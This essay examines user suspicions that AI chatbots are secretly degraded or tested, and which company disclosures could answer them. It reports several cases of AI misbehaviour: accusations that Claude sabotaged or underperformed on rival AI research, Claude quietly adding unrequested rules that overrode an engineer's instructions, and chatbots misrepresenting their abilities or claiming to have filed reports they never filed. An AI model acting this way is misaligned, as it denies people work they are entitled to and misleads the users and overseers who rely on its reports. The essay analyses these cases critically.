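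| Success rate falls from 80% to | Tasks needed with each version | Days at 20 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 2,900 | 147 |
| 70% | 290 | 15 |
| 60% | 80 | 4 |
| 50% | 36 | 2 |

The difference between the two success rates is squared in the formula, so small falls are much harder to detect than large ones. A developer whose old sessions had lost their reasoning, and who now failed at half of her tasks, could have been fairly sure within days that Claude Code was performing worse. Nobody could have detected a three-point fall caused by the length limits through normal use of Claude Code, because the limits were in effect for only four days. If a developer had tried 80 tasks with each version, there is a 29% chance that the worse version would have completed more of them.

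She also can't trust a comparison with last month unless her tasks were equally hard in both months. Programmers often start a project with the easy parts and reach the complicated ones later, which can make an unchanged model seem to have gotten worse.

Large numbers of complaints are more informative, but they can still mislead. If 10,000 developers each do 80 tasks before a certain date and 80 after it, and nothing changes, about 700 of them will still see their success rate fall by ten percentage points or more by chance. They could post sincere, detailed reports of a decline that never happened. If the true rate falls by three points, about 1,600 will see a drop that large. Someone reading a forum would see hundreds of angry messages in both cases. The company can learn something from the rise from 700 to 1,600 if it knows how many complaints to expect in a normal month and no viral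 post has prompted people to look for faults.

Anthropic can do much better than either. It can give both versions the same tasks, repeat them thousands of times and remove one line of the prompt at a time. Yet it failed for weeks to detect the effect of the length limits, because it had not run the evaluation that showed this effect.

### Secret limits on AI research

Complaints continued after the postmortem. Grush wrote in *I used to love Claude* (July 2026) that newer models misread his intentions and suspected him of asking about more controversial subjects than he was. In September, The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected Hacker News attacks on the new Claude Fable 5.1, including the charge that Anthropic had "nerfed" (weakened) it. The site's purpose is to document AI's drawbacks, so its selection doesn't show what most users thought. In both cases people were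 mainly comparing new models, which Anthropic had announced, with old ones.

A case from June was different because Anthropic had secretly limited what Claude Fable 5 would do for some research on large language models when it released the model. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) describes a policy that "discreetly hamstrung" researchers who used Fable 5 to create competing models. Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits on 10 June, after two days. According to *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026), the safeguards have since either visibly blocked a request or passed it to another model and notified the user.

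For those two days, researchers were right if they suspected that Anthropic had deliberately and secretly made Claude worse at their work. Less than seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had assured customers that it never intentionally degraded its models. It may have seen the limits as a safeguard against misuse rather than a loss of quality, but a researcher who got a weak answer with no notice of the limits could not know to look elsewhere.

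The episode gave people a reason for later suspicions. On 24 November, the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of research. The post got nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano had built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that passed Claude's work to models from OpenAI or Google.

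Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his own pictures. The one he had built with Claude looked worse after 24,000 training steps than the one built with Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000. He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched" and that removing its changes made his software 1.6 times faster.

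Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He admitted the hidden limits in June had been a mistake and said people were now sharing screenshots of an outdated system card for Fable 5. He also confirmed that Anthropic had trained the current model, Fable 5.2, to limit its skill at some research on language models to about the level of the earlier Opus 5.5.

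Anthropic announced this limit when it released the model. It applies to work that could most directly speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models or writing the low-level programs that make them run fast on AI chips. Anthropic says the limit does not affect ordinary machine-learning research or programming. A user who finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 at designing a language model is therefore seeing a deliberate, public restriction. Sabotage would mean that Claude spoiled work it could do well, or gave a bad answer to hide a refusal.

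The published evidence does not establish that Claude was secretly made worse. Astropulse compared two training runs, which can differ because of a single bad setting. His audit shows that Claude's code was slower than necessary, but so is much ordinary code, and a second programmer can often speed it up. The interpretation that the slow parts were deliberate came from Gemini, a competitor's model used by someone who already suspected Claude. Commenters on Hacker News thought that Claude and Codex made equally clumsy choices on unusual problems.

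Schirano reported that when he confronted Claude, it admitted its errors but didn't explain them. Like ChatGPT's confession to Torres, this is poor evidence. 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, summarises the software developer Drew Breunig's view that questioning a model proves nothing, particularly after a long and frustrating session. Models almost always apologise, he argued, even if they made the right choice. Breunig also thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people who do advanced AI research.

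In a complaint unrelated to AI research, Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating start-up Keeper, published logs in which Claude appeared to obstruct an engineer who wanted users to be able to choose matches by race and skin colour. Kozloski said Claude had quietly added rules that ignored users' stated preferences. If that is accurate, Claude made a change the engineer had not asked for and did not clearly tell him about it. Many people would approve of Claude's reluctance, but an open refusal would have let the engineer decide what to do next. The logs do not show that Anthropic had trained Claude to behave this way.

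Arbus suspected that many of the reports came from what he called overcaution, in which Claude makes rules for itself during long tasks and then follows them too rigidly. He said that Opus 5.5, which did not have the training limit, did this too. He advised users to ask Claude to list the rules it had made and to cancel the ones they did not want. Asking for the rules can work because they may be in the text of the conversation, but Claude cannot look up the reasons for its training there.

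Cornelißen notes that nobody has independently investigated the accusations, and that the limit in Fable 5.2 may also affect work users consider ordinary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning requests can trigger its visible blocks.

Researchers could test the accusation without Anthropic's help. They would write pairs of programming tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, with one for a rival language model and the other for, say, a weather forecast. Claude would do each task in a fresh session, and a program that was not given the purpose would check whether the result worked. To detect a fall in success from 80% to 70%, they would need about 290 runs for each purpose. A clear gap would show that Claude did worse work on rival models, but the researchers would still have to find out whether Anthropic had intended it.

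## Which disclosures answer which suspicions

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the limits it put on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. A researcher who had read the card knew that some requests about advanced AI would quietly go to a weaker model, but she could not tell whether the request she had just made was one of them. After complaints, Anthropic promised that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, an older model, and that developers using the API would get a reason for every refusal.

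Companies disclose a lot about their chatbots, but often in a place or at a time that doesn't help someone who has become suspicious. Researchers have hardly tested whether these disclosures change what users believe, so most of the evidence comes from what happened when companies made them.

### Which model answered, and what has changed

Naming the model beside each answer addresses the suspicion that a company has secretly switched models. ChatGPT shows the name when a user points at an answer, and Claude announces when it switches to a fallback model. But the label is only as accurate as the record it comes from. In August 2026, ChatGPT users reported that answers from a smaller model were labeled GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could prevent this by taking the label from the server's record of which model ran. Giving a short reason for a switch, such as a usage limit or a safety rule, would also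 spare users from guessing why it happened.

A label can't show whether the switch was justified. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to Anthropic's restriction itself. He wanted the company with the best model to stop using it for frontier AI research while everyone else had access. A label also can't show a limit that a company has trained into the named model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2.

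When the name stays the same, users need a dated list of changes to the product. OpenAI publishes release notes for ChatGPT, and Anthropic keeps a changelog for Claude Code. Such a list can confirm that something changed on a certain day or, if complete, that nothing did.

Anthropic's lower effort setting shows that a single notice may achieve little. Besides the message announcing the change, Claude Code displayed the effort level the first few times people opened it, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny). Fortune (2026) reported that he rejected complaints about a lack of transparency. Anthropic then added startup notices and an on-screen selector, yet most users still did not switch back. Some probably preferred the lower setting. Others may have dismissed the message in early March and not thought of it when Claude wrote bad code three weeks later. People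 look for an explanation when something goes wrong, so a list of changes they can find then may help more than a message on the day of the change.

A changelog also lists only the changes engineers meant to make. An entry for 26 March would have mentioned a faster way to resume old sessions but not the bug that came with it, because nobody at Anthropic knew about the bug. The date alone would still have helped customers whose records showed when their own problems began.

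Published system prompts could correct mistaken beliefs about what a company has told its chatbot to do. Anthropic has published the prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the prompts of its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025, after someone changed one without authorisation and Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated answers. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, outsiders found a recent instruction in the published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI later blamed a different set of instructions, so the published prompt did not fully explain what had happened.

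Anthropic did not publish the wording of Claude Code's length limits until its postmortem, three days after removing them. If it had published the wording on 16 April, customers could have added it to their own API requests and pooled their results. Together, a few hundred customers might have detected a drop in quality too small for any one of them to notice. Anthropic has since opened an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain its product decisions.

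Access to a version that doesn't change is better still, because users can give it and the new version the same tasks. Developers often have this option through the API, but people who use the chat window mostly don't. Companies have reasons to limit access, since every old version takes up computing power and keeps its faults, as GPT-4o did. Keeping the previous version available for a few months after each update would give users time to compare the two, and would take less computing power than keeping it for good.

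### What a notice of an A/B test could contain

Anthropic's pricing test of April 2026 shows how revealing only part of an experiment can damage trust. The test covered about 2% of new sign-ups, but Anthropic also changed the public pricing page and the documentation, which people outside the test could see. Its head of growth called this a mistake and said the company had changed both back. In *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, Willison (2026) called the afternoon's events a "trust bonfire" and asked whether this meant the experiment was still running, "just not visible to the rest of the world".

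A notice could have told people in a few lines whether the test affected them. Here is an invented one for a test of how a chatbot ends its answers:

> **We are testing how answers end.** From 1 to 28 March 2027, some people's answers will finish with an offer to do more, and other people's will stop without one. The model, your usage limits and your price will stay the same. A computer picked 2% of adults with personal accounts at random, including you, and nothing you have written affected the choice. Software will count how often people rate an answer, complain about one, or come back the next day. Nobody will read your chats for this test, and it does not change your training setting. You can leave by opening Settings and choosing Tests, then Leave. Your next answer will come from the standard version, and you will lose no features. We will publish the results by 30 April, even if we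 drop the change.

The sentence about random choice addresses the fear that the company has singled the user out. From the list of measurements, ChatGPT users in April 2025 would have learned that OpenAI was counting daily returns. The same settings page could show everyone else that no test is running on their account. That would also help the two friends who get different answers on the same evening.

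Companies may object that people behave differently when they know about a test. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) studied what happens when people learn the scores that an algorithm has given them. They warn that isolated transparency measures can have considerable side effects, such as feedback loops. For example, a user who knows that a company is testing how answers end may start paying attention to the endings.

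This matters less than it seems to, because both groups get the same notice. If it makes everyone a little more critical, the difference between the versions stays about the same. The notice distorts the result only if it affects one group more than the other, for instance because people with the new version recognise it. A company can measure this by telling a random half of each group at the start and the other half at the end:

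$$\text{distortion}=(B_{\text{told}}-A_{\text{told}})-(B_{\text{untold}}-A_{\text{untold}})$$

Suppose version B gets five more thumbs-up per thousand answers than version A among people who knew about the test, but only two more among people who didn't. The notice accounts for three of the five. If this distortion is close to zero in several such trials, the company has little reason not to tell everyone from the start.

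Letting people leave can also make B look more popular than it is, if those who dislike B leave and the company drops them from the results. The usual remedy is to keep counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, and to report how many left.

Large companies run many tests at once, and users would soon ignore notices if every test came with one. A sensible rule would be to notify people when a test changes what answers contain, how the chatbot treats someone in distress, or what a paying customer gets, and to put the rest, such as a new menu colour, on a public list. The 40-line cap on Claude Code's plans would have required a notice.

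### Whether any law requires such a notice

No law in force clearly requires a company to tell users that they are in an ordinary A/B test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, make large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, but neither requires companies to disclose such tests to users.

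The U.S. Congress' *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2021), or DETOUR Act, would have come much closer. It applied to services with more than 100 million users in a month. These services would have needed consent for experiments, and a clause in their general terms would not have been enough. At least every 90 days, they would have had to tell the people affected what the research was for. They would also have had to publish any experiment meant to increase engagement or sales. An independent board could have rejected experiments. An industry body could have declared small changes of style, layout or text harmless, if they were not meant to obtain data or consent.

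The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *DETOUR Act* (2021). The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2023) announced a new version in July 2023, which also did not become law. The 90-day rule is still a useful model because it would let a company finish a short test before describing it.

Maryland has an older law that might apply. *Health-General § 13-2002*, which was still in the Maryland Code in 2026, requires anyone doing research on a human subject to follow the federal rules, even if those rules would not otherwise cover the research. According to the Maryland Attorney General, the law also gives anyone the right to request the minutes of a research review board, and lets the state go to court to stop unlawful research.

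In 2014, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook had broken this law with its emotion study. They made the same charge against the dating site OkCupid, which had lied to some users about how well they matched, as MediaPost reported. Neither company had described its experiment to the people in it or let them opt out. Facebook replied that the law did not apply to research a company does to improve its own services. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* supported Facebook's position. No court appears to have settled the question.

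Even on the professors' reading, the Maryland law might not cover many A/B tests. It removes the federal limits on who must follow the rules but keeps the federal definition of research, and a test run only to choose between two endings may not meet that definition. A company that publishes a paper about the result will find it harder to argue that it wasn't doing research, so the law might discourage companies from publishing their findings. Where a review board waives consent, the federal rules still expect researchers to inform people afterwards if appropriate.

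### Postmortems, honest chatbots and replies from people

Users can learn from a postmortem that they were right about a fault, when it began and what caused it. Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem listed separate dates and models for each of three changes, which explained why customers had disagreed about whether Claude was worse. Anthropic published it 50 days after the first change.

Postmortems are weaker evidence about motives, because a careful company and a cynical one would both deny bad intentions. Embarrassing admissions and compensation deserve more weight. OpenAI, for example, said it had released its flattering update despite testers' doubts. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on the day it published its account, which meant supplying them with more computing power.

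Users such as Torres and Brooks got their explanations from the chatbot, and no postmortem would have reached them in time. The most useful change for them would be to train models to state truthfully what they can't know or do. If a user asks ChatGPT to report a conversation, it should say that it can't and link to the reporting form. If a user asks whether OpenAI has flagged the chat, it should say that it can't see such records, because it has no basis for a confident "yes" or "no".

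Moore and colleagues found that all 19 users whose chats they studied had received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its sentience or its abilities. Conversations tended to last longer after such messages, though users who were already absorbed may have drawn more of them. In later tests on excerpts from these chats, GPT-5.4 misrepresented its abilities far less often than Grok 4.20 did, which suggests that companies can reduce the problem. Companies could also let the chatbot look up facts about the account, such as the training setting and any active test, so that it could report them instead of guessing.

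A support channel staffed by people would give users a second source to compare with the chatbot. It could also give each report a number and show whether a person has read it. If Brooks had been able to look up a report number on OpenAI's website, he could have found out within a minute that ChatGPT had filed nothing.

This would be expensive but possible. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users wrote each week, and each message took 15 minutes, OpenAI would need about 500 full-time staff. It could start with people in crisis and people whose chatbot had told them to contact the company. So far, most of the evidence on support is of failures, such as the generic replies Brooks received.

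### What researchers and auditors can see

Some users suspect that AI companies are hiding how many people their chatbots harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% was about 560,000 people a week. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT had made worse.

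In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu points out that the same announcement advertised a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory answers. She quotes a warning from Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who analysed Brooks's chat, that companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company".

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data and to commit to publishing safety studies whatever the outcome. The commitment to publish would address Adler's objection more directly than sharing data.

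Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a limited data-sharing pilot that year with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers received counts and short descriptions of similar conversations, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic could object to their papers only over privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy. It withheld 1.8% to 3.3% of the descriptions from each group and published the rest.

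Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying unsuccessfully to identify users from the results. This is good evidence that a company can share something useful without exposing people. But Anthropic had chosen groups it already knew and trusted. Claude's summaries can also exaggerate. The company warned the researchers that if a question forces Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one in ordinary chats too.

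The method is also poorly suited to studying delusions. If signs of psychosis or mania appeared in Claude conversations at the rate OpenAI found in ChatGPT messages, 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 cases. Anthropic leaves out groups with too few users and plans to raise the minimum substantially, so these cases could be missing from the results. Each study also draws a new random sample, so researchers can't follow one person over several months to see whether the suspicion or the delusion came first.

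Users with questions about their own chats need clearer settings. In September 2026, users on Hacker News reported that ChatGPT's training switch had come back on after an app update or a change of plan. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collected their reports and added that several users in the EU had found the switch still off. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. Either the switch or a form on its privacy website is enough to opt out.

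The users may have been looking at a different account or misremembering their choice, or the switch may be faulty. A dated history beside the switch would settle most such disputes by listing every change and whether the user or the company made it. OpenAI could also state there that opting out does not remove chats from models it has already trained.

Only an outside audit could check whether the opt-out switch works. An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could search the training data for chats from a sample of accounts that had opted out. Users could then rely on someone other than the company, though they would still have to trust the auditor.

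EU law will soon require audits of ChatGPT, though they may not cover this. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says these duties include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for approved researchers. The risks OpenAI must assess include effects on mental well-being.

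The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but nobody yet knows whether the Commission will agree. The audits will test whether OpenAI obeys the Digital Services Act, not whether it keeps every promise on its help pages. Regulators may also ask how a company tests its algorithms, so they could learn about an A/B test that its users never hear of.

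### Whether explanations change beliefs

All these disclosures depend on people revising their beliefs when they get better information. A classroom study gives some evidence that people do this with beliefs about how language models work. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) describe a program they built that trains a tiny language model in a web browser. Students choose a text, such as a set of children's stories, and watch the output change within minutes from random letters to something like sentences.

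At a Finnish university, 162 first-year students explained why language models sometimes write nonsense, used one for homework, and then answered the question again. Mentions of two misconceptions, that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. Explanations based on training data rose from 20 to 62.

Chance is an unlikely reason for a change that large. Because the same students answered twice, the fairest test considers only those who changed their explanation. In the least favourable case, all 20 who first blamed the data dropped that explanation and 62 others took it up. This gives

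$$z=\frac{62-20}{\sqrt{62+20}}\approx 4.6,$$

and a value above 2 is already unlikely to arise by chance. But the study had no control group, so some students might have improved simply by thinking about the question for a week or looking up the answer.

Some of the new explanations may also be wrong about ChatGPT. Students often wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short. That is true of a toy model trained in a browser, but ChatGPT's errors often have other causes. The browser program also does not include human feedback. Many chatbots now search the web, so a bad search can indeed produce a bad answer.

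Telling people how the technology works had less effect in two experiments reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In November 2024, 470 American adults without expertise in AI watched either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated on a seven-point scale how much such models have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

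The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups, but the machine and tool videos did not lower it. Emotion ratings had little room to fall, since they averaged only 1.62 outside the companion group. Yet people who had seen any video were more confident in their ratings (4.95, against 4.47 without one), so a short explanation can apparently make people surer of what they already think.

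In August 2025, another 604 people answered factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot whose answers sometimes contradicted themselves. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on the contradictory answers. So an explanation may make people more careful with a chatbot even if it does not change their view of its mind.

More explanation can also reduce trust. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 online students whose classmates had graded their essays. A program adjusted the grades because some students grade more harshly than others. Kizilcec randomly varied how much the students learned about this process, then measured their trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6.

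| What people saw | Average trust if the grade was lower than expected | Average trust if it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the explanation and the original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed people trusted the grading more when they got the explanation, but showing them the original marks as well undid the gain. Kizilcec suggests that the marks may have confused them or drawn their attention back to the bad result. The groups were small. If about half of each group was disappointed, a rise as large as the one from 3.02 to 3.72 would occur by chance roughly 8% of the time, and a fall as large as the one to 2.77 about 3% of the time. The experiment is a reason to test explanations before using them widely, but it doesn't establish a general limit on how much people should know.

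Kizilcec's result suggests that OpenAI should explain the rule behind ChatGPT's safety router rather than show each message's score. A grieving user might accept that OpenAI sends some painful conversations to a model it considers safer. She would probably be less comfortable learning that a program had scored her message about her father at 0.71 for distress. Users should still be able to see the score if they ask, because a company could otherwise use Kizilcec's result as an excuse to publish only reassuring information.

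None of these experiments tested beliefs about a company's secret conduct. A student who understands pre-training may still think, perhaps correctly, that OpenAI lies about its A/B tests.

### When people do not believe the company

Someone who distrusts OpenAI has little reason to believe its denial of a secret test, because the company might deny the test even if it were real. A disclosure is more credible if other people could expose a false one.

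| Disclosure | Suspicion it could answer | How outsiders could catch a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Model named beside each answer | The company switched my model | Compare the label with browser data or an account export |
| Dated changelog | Something changed last week | Match it against customers' own records |
| Published system prompt | The company told it to answer like this | Give the same prompt to the model through the API |
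| Notice of experiments | I am in a secret test | Look for unexplained differences between many accounts |
| Fixed versions | The new version is worse | Repeat the same tasks on both |
| Postmortem | The company is hiding what went wrong | Interview staff, as newspapers did about the GPT-4o update |
| Honest statements about abilities | The chatbot knows the company's plans | Test many models on the same conversations |
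| Replies from people | Nobody reads complaints | Send trial reports |
| Data for researchers | The company is hiding how many people it harms | Let researchers choose the questions and publish freely |
| Plain data settings | The company trains on my chats | Plant a random number in several chats, though only a match reveals much |
| Outside audit | The company breaks its promises | Have a regulator check the auditor's work |

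Audits would add the most for experiments and data settings, where checks are weakest and users can find out the least for themselves.

Published details can also lead to new theories. In November 2026, people who accused Claude of sabotage were sharing an old system card that described limits Anthropic had since changed. Clear dates and a note on the old document linking to the new one would prevent some of this. They won't persuade everyone; some people still believe Facebook listens through phones, despite technical evidence against it. But secrecy can also create distrust, because users who discover a hidden practice have good reason to wonder what else the company has hidden.

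Facts may reduce ordinary distrust, but a delusion, by definition, persists despite them. Someone who is certain an experiment is aimed at her can take the sample notice as a confession, and the words "picked at random" as part of the deception. She needs a doctor, as Tan did, and people she knows who will stay in touch without arguing about every detail.

Family members often can't tell at first which kind of belief they are dealing with. Brooks seemed immovable for three weeks, then changed his mind after a single answer from Gemini. So it makes sense to offer the facts calmly and see whether they have any effect, while getting help for someone who has stopped sleeping or talks of harming anyone. Explanations probably help most before a spiral begins. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, warning users that a chatbot might flatter them prevented most of the false certainty.

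For people already in trouble, the chatbot's behavior matters more than the company's disclosures. In the chats that Moore and colleagues studied, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of these cases. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that the researchers want clear rules for when a company must step in, and suggest filters that detect harmful conversations.

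The researchers acknowledge that privacy could be an obstacle to such filters. A program that looks for signs of delusion has to process everybody's chats, so a user who fears surveillance will be right that software is examining hers. A company that uses such a filter should explain in its ordinary settings what the software looks for, when a person may read the chat, and whom that person may contact. Users can take this in more easily when they are not in crisis.
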